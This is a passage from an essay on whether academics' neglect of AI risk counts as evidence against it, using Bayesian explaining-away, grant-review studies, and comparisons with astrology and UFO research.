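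The result about journals is less secure than the result about citations. Before adjustment, Wang and colleagues found that novel papers appeared in journals with higher Impact Factors on average. Novel papers appeared in journals with lower Impact Factors only after the analysis adjusted for field, team size and similar factors. Other measures of novelty have also given different results. Wang and colleagues cite work by Pierre Azoulay and others in which papers with unusual combinations of keywords received fewer citations.

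The chance of getting a publishable result depends mainly on the available data and methods, which aren't necessarily better for important questions. So the risk of having nothing to publish should deter researchers from important questions about as much as from unimportant ones. This isn't always a fault of academia, since researchers may be right to leave an intractable question alone.

### Questions without a discipline

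Some questions do not fit within the disciplines that define most academic jobs. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that no field of experts studies when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. His own estimate draws on AI research, neuroscience, economic history and the philosophy of probability, and no job or credential covers all of them. He thinks relying on AI researchers alone would be like relying on companies that develop solar panels or extract oil to forecast climate change.

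Karnofsky also doubts that the question has "the right shape for an academic field." Academics tend to ask how something works in general, while a forecaster asks what will happen in a particular case. He gives three comparisons:

| Practical question | Academic question on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Who will win the election? (the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight) | How do governments and constituents interact? (political science) |
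| Is this price going up or down? (financial traders) | Why do recessions exist? (economics) |
| Which charity will help people the most per dollar? (the charity evaluator GiveWell) | What causes poverty, and what can reduce it? (development economics) |

Karnofsky was writing about when powerful AI will come, but whether it will be dangerous is much the same kind of question. If he is right, universities would have had trouble accommodating that question too, however much it mattered. Few political scientists predict elections, and people don't take this as a sign that the results are unimportant.

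He concedes in a footnote that climate science is an academic field that puts a lot of work into forecasting. But climate scientists also had things to measure and explain, such as past temperatures and the behavior of the atmosphere, so a researcher could build a career without ever making a forecast. Before 2015 there was much less to measure about machines more capable than people. Climate science still limits the argument, because it shows that universities can make room for a forecasting question when enough people think it matters. The three comparisons limit it too, because elections, prices and charities all get plenty of study outside universities. For questions of this kind, neglect by everyone would therefore be much stronger evidence than neglect by academics.

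Questions that fall between disciplines may also have more trouble getting funding. For *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) obtained all 18,476 proposals to a national grant program in Australia from 2010 to 2014, including the rejected ones. Applicants chose from 1,238 codes for fields of research and gave each chosen code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues used a biodiversity formula from ecology to turn these percentages into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mix of very distant fields.

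Bromham and colleagues found that the more interdisciplinary a research proposal was, the lower its chance of funding. Their fitted equation gives a chance of about 21 percent for proposals with an interdisciplinarity score of 0 and about 15 percent for those with a score of 1. The pattern held in nearly all fields and did not depend on the applicant's university or the number of investigators. However, they did not measure the quality of the proposals, and they acknowledge that interdisciplinary ones may differ in quality on average.

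Even if bias explains the whole difference, the difference is modest. In the model, cutting the chance of success by that proportion would raise the credit a speculative question needs from 70 to about 98. That would deter some undecided researchers, but it could hardly keep a whole profession away from a question many of its members wanted to study.

### What grant reviewers mark down

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report an experiment that casts some doubt on a common explanation for the Australian result, that panels lack the expertise to judge every part of a mixed proposal. They recruited 142 researchers at an American medical school to review 150 short proposals for research on an endocrine disease. They assigned each reviewer 15 proposals at random, which gave 2,130 scores, and kept applicants and reviewers anonymous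 to each other.

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers from outside the disease's field scored proposals 0.37 points higher, on a 10-point scale, than reviewers within it. The most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest. Because reviewers were assigned at random, distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. If the same is true elsewhere, a question with no home discipline might even benefit from reviewers who know little about it.

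Novelty had the opposite effect. Boudreau and colleagues measured it by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The predicted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

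Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, so this result depends on statistical controls for the applicant's record, the topic and the form of the proposal. They had those controls for only 689 of the scores. Without controls, the penalty for novelty shrank to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that the controls remove distortions, and adding more did not weaken the effect. But they could not rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

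A low score can end a project, whatever the reason for it. Boudreau and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health funds fewer than one application in six, and they cite earlier research in which applicants gave up between a third and a half of their rejected projects. But reviewers can give a proposal extra points for the importance of its question, so grant review should deter researchers less from important questions than from trivial ones. How much less depends on whether reviewers can recognize importance in unfamiliar work, and Boudreau and colleagues suspect that reviewers often misunderstand ideas from outside the established way of thinking.

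### The cost to reputation

Some topics damage a researcher's standing just because she works on them. The philosopher Huw Price calls this a reputation trap. In the model, raising the damage from 1 unit to 10 raises the credit that the speculative question needs from 70 to 160. Good work offers little protection, because colleagues who object to the topic may never read it.

Stigma should damage a tenured professor's career less than that of a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends next year. So if stigma explains why a topic is neglected, the few people who work on it should tend to be senior, have their own money, or work outside universities. If the topic is neglected because it is unimportant, there is no particular reason to expect that pattern.

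Colleagues who laugh at a topic because it resembles science fiction would laugh whether or not it mattered, so their ridicule deters researchers from important and unimportant questions alike. Contempt from colleagues who have read the arguments and found them poor is closer to rejection, and it is some evidence against the topic. Someone who cites stigma to explain neglect therefore needs to show that people formed their low opinion without examining the question.

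### Why reviewers' track records do not settle the matter

Defenders of academic judgment also have good evidence. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that, among research projects the National Institutes of Health had funded over more than two decades, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) found that papers submitted to four top economics journals later received more citations when referees had recommended them more strongly.

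So reviewers can tell good work from bad, at least on average and as measured by citations. This is consistent with the findings on novelty, because a reviewer can rank most proposals sensibly and still undervalue the strangest ones. Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which two reviewers of the same work agreed barely more often than chance, but the average of several unreliable judgments can still be informative. Citations are an imperfect measure, because the people who review for a field are largely the people who write its papers, so reviews and citations may reflect the same blind spots.

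The larger problem is that reviewers judge only what people send them. A university's entrance exam may predict students' grades very well, but the university still doesn't know how people who never took the exam would have done. If many of them stayed away because they couldn't afford the fees, they may include excellent students. Similarly, the researcher in the model never writes a proposal on a speculative question worth 60 units of credit, so reviewers never score one. Even if scores correlated perfectly with citations, the question would still go unstudied.

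The evidence on the other side has the same gap. Bromham and colleagues and Boudreau and colleagues studied only submitted proposals, and Foster and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied only published papers. The missing work could bias these results in either direction. If researchers expect panels to dislike interdisciplinary projects, perhaps only those with very strong ideas apply, and the true penalty is larger than the Australian figures suggest. Or perhaps cautious people stay away while enthusiasts with weak ideas apply anyway, and the penalty partly reflects the weakness of their proposals.

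Better evidence would come from questions that researchers considered and then dropped. A survey could cover these, although respondents may not remember or admit why they dropped a project. Another source of evidence is what happens when a funder starts paying for work on a neglected question. If researchers then take it up, a lack of money was probably one reason they had stayed away, but money attracts people to unimportant questions too. It would be more informative to see whether people outside the new field found the results useful.

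## How an incentive explanation weakens the inference

A reader who accepts that academic rewards may have kept researchers away from AI risk still has to decide how much that should change her opinion of the risk. This depends on what else could have caused the neglect, and on how learning about one possible cause changes the probability of the others.

### Two causes of one silence

Whether academics study a question depends partly on how important it is and partly on what their profession rewards. The simplest version of the incentive reply assumes that universities would have rewarded the same work whether or not AI was dangerous. An outsider sees only that hardly anyone studied AI risk, and has to infer why. The question may have been unimportant, the rewards may have discouraged work on it, or both.

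When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one is present usually gives us less reason to suspect the other. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) studied this pattern, called explaining away, in an experiment reported in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. They imagine islands where three kinds of mosquito carry a disease called Ling fever. In any month, each kind has a 70 percent chance of giving a person an infected bite. Such a bite causes the fever 90 percent of the time if it comes from a Reb mosquito, 50 percent if from a Mar, and 10 percent if from a Murb.

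If an islander has the fever, the probability that a Mar bit her rises from 70 percent to about 75 percent. If a test then shows that a Reb bit her, the probability of a Mar bite falls to about 71 percent, because the Reb bite is enough to explain the fever. If the test instead rules out a Reb bite, the probability of a Mar bite rises to about 95 percent.

Academics might neglect AI risk because it is unimportant or because working on it is poorly rewarded. Neglect alone makes it more probable that the risk is unimportant, but evidence that rewards discouraged the work lowers that probability. Evidence that academics could easily have built careers on AI risk raises it, so a critic who can show this has a much better argument than one who only points to the neglect.

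The probability of a Mar bite stays slightly above 70 percent because a Reb bite doesn't always cause the fever. Cruz and colleagues point out that the probability of the other cause returns exactly to its starting value only if the known cause was certain to produce the effect.

Physicists face a similar problem when they try and fail to find an alternative to a theory. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) shows that this failure can support the theory, because it suggests that few alternatives exist. (Eva and Hartmann based their model of missing arguments on the one in this paper.) But the failure also suggests that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and it may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. If so, the argument is weaker, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the theory.

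People are not very good at judging the size of these effects, so it is safer to calculate them. Cruz and colleagues asked 37 people whether news about one bite made another more probable, less probable or neither. When a test ruled out one bite, the probability of the other rose by an average of 16 percentage points, and most people noticed. When a test confirmed one bite, the probability of the other fell by about 4 points, but people chose "less probable" no more often than chance would predict.

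### A worked example

Before considering whether academics have studied AI risk, a reader might think there is a 20 percent chance that it is an important question. She might then consider two pictures of academia. In the first, rewards track importance, so academics neglect only 10 percent of important questions and 90 percent of unimportant ones. In the second, academics are discouraged from studying questions like this one by factors such as stigma and poor odds of a publishable result, so they neglect 90 percent of the important ones and 98 percent of the unimportant ones.

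If rewards track importance, the probability that the question is important, given neglect, is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

If rewards suppress study, it is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.187

If rewards track importance, the likelihood ratio against importance is 9, and neglect lowers her probability that the topic is important from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. If rewards suppress study, the ratio is about 1.09, and the same neglect lowers her probability only to 18.7 percent.

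Even in the second picture, academics prefer important questions. They study 10 percent of them and only 2 percent of the unimportant ones. But they neglect so many questions of both kinds that neglect is only weak evidence that a question is unimportant. Study would be much stronger evidence of importance. If academics did take up the question, its probability of being important would rise from 20 percent to about 56 percent.

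The reader probably doesn't know which picture is right. If she gives them even odds, she has to average the probabilities of neglect:

P(neglect | important) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

P(neglect | unimportant) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.94

The likelihood ratio against importance is 0.94 / 0.5 = 1.88, and the probability of importance falls to 11.7 percent. Other degrees of confidence give other results:

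| Probability that rewards suppress study | Likelihood ratio against importance | Probability of importance after neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 5.04 | 4.7% |
| 25% | 3.07 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1.88 | 11.7% |
| 75% | 1.37 | 15.4% |
| 90% | 1.19 | 17.4% |
| 100% | 1.09 | 18.7% |

If incentives are only a possible explanation for the neglect of AI risk, the neglect is weaker evidence against the risk's importance, but it still counts. If someone starts with a 20 percent probability that AI risk is important and gives the incentive explanation a 10 percent chance, the neglect should still lower her estimate to under 5 percent. She would need good evidence that academic rewards suppressed the work to bring her estimate most of the way back to 20 percent.

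The table also shows that even a 25 percent chance of suppression reduces the ratio from 9 to about 3. Anyone who treats neglect as strong evidence against AI risk therefore has to be nearly sure that academic rewards did not cause the neglect, and showing that the incentive explanation is unproven is not enough.

### Neglect as evidence about rewards

At even odds, the result of 11.7 percent is a little above the midpoint between 2.7 and 18.7 because neglect is more common when rewards suppress study. Observing neglect therefore raises the probability of suppression from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

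That shift is larger for people who already believe in the risk. Suppose an enthusiast is 90 percent sure that the question is important and also starts with even odds on suppression. When she learns of the neglect, her probability of importance falls to about 83 percent, while her probability of suppression rises from 50 to about 83 percent. She expected an important question to attract researchers, and when it didn't, she mostly blamed the rewards.

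She has followed the same rules as the more doubtful reader, though this can look like an excuse. Gershman (2018) argues more generally in *How to never be wrong* that beliefs can rationally survive contrary evidence, because the evidence counts partly against the assumptions that connect it to the belief. Here, the connecting assumption is that academics study what matters.

She would be wrong to use her 83 percent as the starting figure for a new calculation, because she would be counting the neglect twice, once as evidence that rewards were bad and again after discounting it because rewards were bad. The starting figure has to come from something other than the neglect, such as evidence about hiring, grants and journals.

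### Full, partial and no cancellation

An incentive explanation cancels the inference completely if it implies that academics would have been just as likely to neglect the question whether or not it was important. In Stephens's example, a friend covers up any bear tracks, so clean snow is no evidence that bears are absent. Similarly, academic neglect would be no evidence against the importance of AI risk if rewards ruled out the work altogether, or if researchers chose questions only by some feature unrelated to importance, such as how much data was available.

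More often, the incentive explanation cancels only part of the inference. This happens when a reader is unsure whether a powerful incentive existed, like the reader with even odds, or is certain of an incentive that was only moderately powerful. If rewards definitely led academics to neglect 50 percent of important questions and 94 percent of unimportant ones, the ratio is again 1.88. Strong evidence of a weak effect therefore doesn't help the incentive reply much. The Australian funding penalty for interdisciplinary research may well be real, but an effect that modest would by itself leave most of the inference intact.

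Some incentive explanations don't weaken the inference, because they concern the wrong period or the wrong people. Ridicule that began in 2010 can't explain why nobody worked on a question in 1990. Pressures on philosophers don't explain why computer scientists neglected a question, unless the computer scientists were waiting for philosophers to take it up first.

Incentives can even strengthen the evidence. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) reports experiments in which people trusted a source more when it shared in the pay-offs, as a Bayesian model predicted. Similarly, if a university had offered a large prize for identifying a serious danger from AI, and capable researchers who knew about the prize had still shown no interest, their neglect would have been stronger evidence against AI risk than neglect by researchers with nothing to gain.

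### Back to the starting point and no further

In the worked example, a reader who is certain of suppression still reaches only 18.7 percent. If the cancellation were perfect, she would return to her initial 20 percent. The incentive explanation, like the closed street outside the empty restaurant, undercuts the argument from neglect but doesn't rebut its conclusion.

An incentive explanation can raise the probability that AI risk is important without being evidence for it. A reader who has taken neglect at face value and then becomes certain of suppression moves from 2.7 percent to 18.7 percent. This increase only corrects her earlier reduction, which was too large, though she may feel that she has learned something in favor of AI risk. Only evidence about AI can show whether her original 20 percent was too low.

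The incentive explanation also doesn't weaken doubts about AI risk that don't depend on academics' neglect of the subject. Someone who found a flaw in the arguments for AI risk can accept the explanation completely and remain just as doubtful.

But people may be wrong about which kind of doubt they have. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, describes a woman who tastes milk to check whether it has gone off, without realizing that she is judging it mostly by smell. Someone tells her that her sense of smell is producing random hallucinations. Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably go on believing the milk is fine, because she believes smell played no part in her judgment. A skeptic who thinks he rejected AI risk on its merits, but was swayed by the lack of professors who believed in it, is in much the same position. He may be reasonable in Sturgeon's sense, but his opinion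 is less well founded than he thinks.

### When silence does support a claim

Silence that can be explained usually leaves us where we started, but there are exceptions. The most familiar is a husband who says nothing when his wife asks whether he is having an affair. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models cases like this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. In this network, a biased source whose belief conflicts with what he would like to say will lie if accuracy matters little and stay silent if it matters a lot. A source who knows nothing has no belief to report, so he also stays silent unless he is both biased and free to make things up.

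Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the person asked about it would like to deny it but never lies. If there is an 80 percent chance that he knows the truth, his silence raises the probability of the claim to 83 percent. If that chance is only 20 percent, his silence raises the probability to 56 percent, because he may well be silent out of ignorance. If he would like to assert the claim, his silence counts against it.

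To test the model, Young and colleagues asked 325 people to judge eight scenes in which a politician ignored a question about the effect of tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Another 49 people supplied the starting probabilities. The network's predictions accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the eight average judgments.

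The model fit another of their studies less well. In that study, a man wouldn't say whether a colleague had done something wrong. When the man was the colleague's enemy, people drew stronger conclusions from his silence if he knew less and if accuracy mattered less, the reverse of what the model predicts. Young and colleagues suspect that people saw loyalty among coworkers as another reason to keep quiet, but they haven't found a version of the model that reproduces the result.

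On the marketplace picture, academics would be eager to announce a danger because it would make them famous, so their silence suggests that they had none to announce. According to the incentive reply, they had no such motive. To use their silence as evidence for AI risk, an advocate would also have to show that they wanted to deny the danger, knew enough to have an opinion, and kept quiet when asked because they were unwilling to lie. These conditions might hold for an AI company's chief scientist who refuses to answer a question under oath, but they fit professors before 2015 poorly, since most of them had not been asked.

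Another exception arises if importance and rewards are connected. Wellman and Henrion (1993) note in *Explaining "explaining away"* that confirming one cause can sometimes make another more probable. Cruz and colleagues give the example of two kinds of mosquito that seldom bite but almost always bite together.

An incentive explanation can weaken the advocate's case if universities are fairly good at discouraging nonsense. Suppose rewards suppress study of 60 percent of unimportant questions and only 30 percent of important ones. Learning that rewards suppressed work on AI risk then lowers the probability that the risk is important from 20 percent to 11 percent, and the neglect lowers it further, to about 10 percent.

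If the percentages are reversed, perhaps because important dangers embarrass powerful people, the same discovery raises the probability to 33 percent, and the neglect then lowers it to about 31 percent. The reader ends up above her starting point, but the neglect still counts slightly against importance. The whole increase comes from the claim that rewards suppress important questions in particular, and an advocate who relies on that claim needs separate evidence for it.

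### Are the probabilities invented?

Nobody has measured how often academics neglect important questions, so the 0.1, 0.9 and 0.98 are invented, and so is the 20 percent. The 11.7 percent calculated from them is therefore made up too, and it would be silly to quote it as the probability that AI risk is important.

Changing the starting probability changes the answers a good deal:

| Probability of importance before neglect | After neglect, if rewards track importance | After neglect, at even odds | After neglect, if rewards suppress study |
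|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 34.7% | 47.9% |

The likelihood ratios are the same in every row because they don't depend on the starting probability. People who disagree about AI can therefore still agree on how strong the evidence from neglect is.

The ratios depend on the other inputs. If academics are worse at spotting important questions than the example assumes, and neglect 40 percent of them even when rewards track importance, then neglect under those rewards lowers the probability only from 20 percent to 10 percent. The incentive explanation then matters less, because neglect was weaker evidence to begin with.

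Several conclusions hold for a wide range of figures. Neglect cannot raise the probability that a question is important if importance and rewards are independent and, under either reward system, academics are at least as likely to neglect an unimportant question as an important one. Becoming more confident that rewards suppress study weakens the evidence, provided that neglect is less informative when they do than when they don't. Some evidence against importance remains as long as suppression is uncertain and neglect is informative when rewards track importance.

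Possible suppression also limits how strong the evidence can be. The chance that academics neglect an important question is at least the probability of suppression multiplied by the chance of neglect under suppression. With even odds on suppression and a 0.9 chance of neglect under it, that is 0.45. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, even if academics never miss an important question when rewards are good. A reader with those beliefs who starts with a 20 percent probability that AI risk is important can't reasonably go below about 10 percent because of neglect.

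Dawid and colleagues reach a similar position on the failure to find alternative theories. They prove the direction of the effect from a few inequalities, without assigning numbers, but concede that its size depends on each scientist's judgments. They suggest that scientists could make those judgments less arbitrary by looking at how similar theories fared when tested. The equivalent for neglect would be a record of questions that academics once ignored and later examined. The record would have to include the questions that turned out to be trivial, which are much harder to find because few people write about them.

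## The objection that the explanation would excuse any fringe claim

Astrologers, ghost hunters and inventors of perpetual-motion machines can all explain why universities ignore them. They can say that a young scientist who took up their subject would lose her reputation, that no agency would fund her, and that the professors on hiring committees have built their careers on the accepted view. Much of this is true. But if the same explanation works for astrology as for AI risk, a critic can fairly ask how much it weakens academic neglect as evidence against AI risk.

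### An excuse that every believer has

One problem is that the excuse doesn't separate true claims from false ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 neglected claims are true. If defenders of all 1,000 blame the neglect on career incentives and taboos, hearing that explanation for one of the claims leaves its chance of being true at 1 percent.

A determined believer can also use the excuse to explain away any evidence against his claim. If nobody studies it, he can blame a taboo. If one professor studies it and colleagues laugh at her, he can take that as confirmation of the taboo. If a committee studies it and finds nothing, he can say the members were afraid to find anything.

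The critic can then argue that the explanation leads to an absurd conclusion. People dismiss most fringe claims without examining them because nobody has time to examine 1,000, and part of their justification is that experts don't bother with those claims either. If career incentives and taboos undermine that justification for dismissing AI risk, they also undermine it for dismissing astrology, and a sensible person would have to start taking astrology seriously. That is plainly false, so the critic concludes that there must be something wrong with the incentive explanation.

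### Hanson's demand for outside indicators

Robin Hanson, an economist and a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, has made a similar complaint about contrarians, although he counts himself as one. He thinks contrarian opinions are less accurate on average than standard ones, and that honest contrarians should admit it. In his view, neutral outsiders should give most contrarian opinions a lower probability than the standard view, though perhaps still high enough to justify looking further. He says contrarians who want more credence should point to strong outside indicators, which are signs that outsiders can check and that tend to accompany contrarians being right.

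The 1,000 champions show why this request is reasonable. Suppose 6 of the 10 who are right have some visible mark, such as a record of successful predictions, and only 50 of the 990 who are wrong have it. A champion with the mark then has about an 11 percent chance (6 in 56) of being right. Blaming careers and taboos doesn't help an outsider tell who is right, because all 1,000 do it.

Stories about past heroes don't help much in identifying which fringe claims are sound either. Hanson argues in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose* that the contrarians people celebrate usually belonged to a coalition slightly out of favor, and were not real outsiders. The coalition was powerful enough to win, he says, and afterwards liked to describe itself as having been weak. If so, we can learn little from the famous cases about how often isolated dissenters turn out to be right.

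Hanson applied his skepticism to his former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagrees with him about AI and has long warned that it could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* explains how institutions full of intelligent people can keep producing bad results because nobody inside them gains by doing better. It says readers can expect, about once a year, to improve on the best official advice for their own lives.

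In his review, *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson agrees with that. A driver with a GPS can find a better route than the highway signs offer, because the officials who put up the signs also want to placate residents who dislike through traffic. An investor can do better than her adviser by buying index funds. The experts in these cases are trying to succeed within their own professions, which is not quite the same as solving the driver's or the investor's problem.

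But Yudkowsky also tells readers that they can often pick the right side in a dispute between experts, provided they can follow the arguments and have noticed some good clues. Hanson doesn't think broken institutions support this claim at all. The driver can do better than the road signs because she can choose her own route, but that doesn't help her judge which of two disagreeing traffic engineers is right. To judge that, she has to be better at forming accurate opinions than the engineers, not just better than the average driver. Yudkowsky lists some marks of good judgment, such as using Bayes' rule and abandoning sunk costs, but Hanson found no evidence in the book that people who show them pick the right side more often.

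Hanson guesses that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates care more about the truth, while other people play status games. Hanson calls this "a familiar story from a great many sides in a great many disputes." Most of those sides must be wrong about it. He does concede that if high-status experts deny that their institutions distort their advice, and other people are afraid to contradict them, those who are willing to do so will be right more often on such points.

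This criticism leaves the incentive explanation of neglect largely intact. Hanson accepts that experts often compete for standing at the expense of what outsiders need from them, which is nearly all the explanation requires. He objects to the step from "the experts had bad incentives" to "so this dissenter is right." His objection is strongest where experts have taken sides. In *Prefer Contrarian Questions* he says contrarians should be disturbed by a basic result in the theory of disagreement, that it is irrational for people to disagree knowingly. Someone who takes up a question that experts have ignored mostly avoids this difficulty, because the experts have given no answer for her to reject.

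### Why excusing every claim is not absurd

The argument from absurdity fails because we can excuse the neglect of astrology without having to take astrology seriously. The excuse is an undercutting defeater, so it only returns astrology to the probability it had before anyone considered the neglect, and that probability is tiny.

Suppose astrology starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. On the figures in the earlier worked example, neglect by academics whose rewards track importance would reduce that to about 1 in 90,000. For someone certain that rewards suppress this kind of study, the same neglect would reduce it only to about 1 in 10,900. That is about eight times higher, but astrology is still hardly worth investigating. Under the same incentive explanation, a question that started at 20 percent would fall only to 18.7 percent. A person can therefore accept the explanation for every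 neglected claim and still ignore nearly all of them.

A critic might answer that this takes the low starting figure for granted. An accountant who knows no physics may think perpetual motion is impossible only because physicists don't work on it. If career incentives explain why they don't, she seems to lose her reason for a low estimate. But physicists also believe that energy is conserved, which rules out perpetual motion, and she can rely on that belief without knowing which projects they choose. She can also rely on Hanson's generalization that most contrarian views are wrong. When a claim contradicts nothing experts believe, she has less to go on, so her starting figure should be less extreme.

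Many fringe claims are also poor examples of neglect, because experts examined them. Doctors gave laetrile, a supposed cancer cure made from apricot kernels, to cancer patients in a trial around 1980 and found no benefit. Physicists rushed to test cold fusion in 1989. In controlled tests, astrologers did no better than chance at matching birth charts to personality profiles.

An explanation of why experts avoid a topic is irrelevant to fringe claims that have already been tested. To defend one of those, a believer has to argue that the people who ran the tests misread or misreported the results, which is a much more serious accusation. Thousands of researchers can separately avoid a topic out of ordinary caution, but a rival can expose a false result by repeating the test.

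### Wendt and Duvall on the UFO taboo

UFOs are a harder case than astrology, since most scientists have never looked at the reports and some respectable academics say that a taboo is the reason. The political scientists Wendt and Duvall (2008) gave the most elaborate version of this argument in *Sovereignty and the UFO*. They claim that nobody knows what UFOs are and that the authorities avoid finding out, but they don't claim that UFOs are alien spacecraft.

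People have reported more than 100,000 UFOs since 1947, according to Wendt and Duvall, who admit that this is a conventional figure because no complete database exists. In March 1990, two Belgian fighter jets got a radar lock on an object over Brussels three times, though the pilots never saw it. Each time, the object turned and changed altitude so violently that analysts later estimated forces of 40 times gravity. Many reports turn out to have ordinary causes, but Wendt and Duvall think perhaps 25 to 30 percent resist explanation.

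Wendt and Duvall then consider several reasons for thinking that none of these objects could be alien. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, the stars may be too far apart, and visitors who had traveled so far would surely make contact. They raise objections to each. On distance, for example, they cite computer simulations in which a civilization expanding at well below the speed of light would have reached Earth long ago.

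The last reason is that states watch the skies, so we would know by now. This is the radio listener's reasoning about protests. Wendt and Duvall make the natural reply that no authority has ever really looked, and add that beings able to cross space may also be able to hide. The addition hurts their case more than it helps, because if the visitors can hide that well, a search would find nothing whether or not they were here, and the research Wendt and Duvall recommend would have little point.

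The discovery of alien visitors would be one of the most important events in history, and Wendt and Duvall think this makes even a remote possibility worth investigating. Advocates of AI-risk research reason similarly about extinction, so the comparison is fair. To explain why nobody investigates, Wendt and Duvall say that many scientists privately think UFOs deserve study but "there are no opportunities or incentives to do it," and that the few who have shown a public interest have suffered heavily for it.

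So far Wendt and Duvall's explanation is an ordinary one about incentives, but they add a political theory. They argue that modern states command loyalty on the assumption that only humans can rule. Admitting that an unidentified object might carry a superior intelligence would put that assumption in doubt, so on this theory governments cannot even ask the question. Wendt and Duvall insist that they are not describing a conspiracy. In their account, officials dismiss reports, classify them or laugh at them without anyone having decided to hide the truth, and people who might have spoken up censor themselves.

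Much of the argument depends on who bears the burden of proof. Wendt and Duvall warn skeptics that they risk rejecting a true explanation, which statisticians call a Type II error. Rejecting any explanation carries that risk, and how much it matters depends on how probable the explanation was to begin with. Wendt and Duvall do not estimate that probability.

UFOs have also not been entirely neglected. The physicist Edward Condon led a study for the US Air Force in the late 1960s, and his 1969 report concluded that further work on UFOs probably would not advance science. Wendt and Duvall call the report politicized and methodologically flawed, and compare such official inquiries to show trials. The French government has funded studies of selected cases since 1977, but Wendt and Duvall set these aside because they fall far short of a systematic search.

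Each of these judgments may be right. Together they come close to the believer's trick of treating silence as proof of a taboo and dismissing any inquiry as a sham. Wendt and Duvall avoid this because they describe research that would satisfy them. They want a program that actively searches for UFOs and analyzes the patterns, whereas past inquiries have examined single reports after the event.

### Is there evidence of the taboo apart from the neglect?

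A good incentive explanation, unlike an excuse, is falsifiable. It can be tested in at least five ways, and UFOs are a useful case because much evidence has come in since 2008.

The most basic test is whether there is evidence, other than the neglect itself, that the incentive affects researchers. Such evidence could include refused grants, lost jobs, or researchers who admit to keeping quiet.

There is some evidence that academic incentives discourage research on UFOs. In 2022 Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell sent a survey to 39,984 academics at 144 American universities, and 1,460 answered. Their publisher's summary, *Unidentified aerial phenomena observations reported by almost one fifth* (2023), reports that 4 percent of respondents had done research related to UFOs and 36 percent had some interest in doing it. Fifty-five percent said they would be more likely to do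 such research if they could get funding, and 43 percent if a reputable scholar in their discipline did it first.

Some of the written replies are more informative than the percentages. One recipient told the researchers, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck," according to the University of Virginia's *UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They've Had Strange Sightings* (2023). Another, who reported two sightings, had stopped mentioning them because people thought the story was crazy or a lie. That year, a NASA panel named stigma and poor data as the two main obstacles to learning more about UFOs.

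The percentages are weak evidence because about 96 percent of the academics did not answer, and many of them apparently took the email for spam. If everyone interested in UFO research replied, the interested share is 524 out of 39,984, or 1.3 percent. The true figure could be anywhere between that and about 36 percent. Professors would also be more likely to study almost anything if someone paid them to. To show that money and respectability hold back UFO research in particular, Yingling and colleagues would have needed to ask the same questions about an ordinary topic, such as soil erosion.

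Stigma is real, but there is much less evidence for Wendt and Duvall's political theory. They say the state's insecurity is not conscious, so no official could confirm it, and they infer it mostly from the neglect they use it to explain.

### Does it predict which questions people avoid?

An incentive that keeps researchers away from one question should also keep them away from similar questions, but not from different ones. If scientists avoided UFOs because talk of aliens embarrasses them, they should avoid all research on aliens. But the US government has funded searches for signals from distant civilizations, and astrobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, is a thriving discipline.

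The political theory fits this pattern better, because aliens overhead might threaten governments in a way that aliens around a distant star don't. It can also accommodate the treatment of psychic powers, which scientists scorned at least as much as UFOs. The United States and the Soviet Union both paid for psychic research during the Cold War, hoping to use it for espionage. Wendt and Duvall suggest that states could tolerate the topic because psychic powers, if real, would serve human purposes.

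But the need for publishable data would also lead scientists to search for alien signals and neglect UFOs. An astronomer who listens for signals can choose where to point her telescope, repeat the observation the next night, and publish a paper even if she hears nothing. A UFO appears once, above somebody who wasn't expecting it. A scientist who cared only about publishable data would choose the telescope, even with no fear of ridicule or concern for state sovereignty. Stigma would be the better explanation if scientists also avoided sightings with excellent data, such as several sensors tracking one object at a known distance. Few such sightings are available to them, so on this test the taboo explains the neglect no better than the lack of good data does.

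### What do people with nothing to lose do?

If stigma keeps academics away from UFO research, most of it should come from people who don't need a university's approval. Amateurs have in fact done most of it, and Wendt was already an eminent theorist of international relations when he wrote about the taboo. Even so, according to a 2008 post on Good Authority, a political science site, his article had acquired some notoriety by the time it appeared in print.

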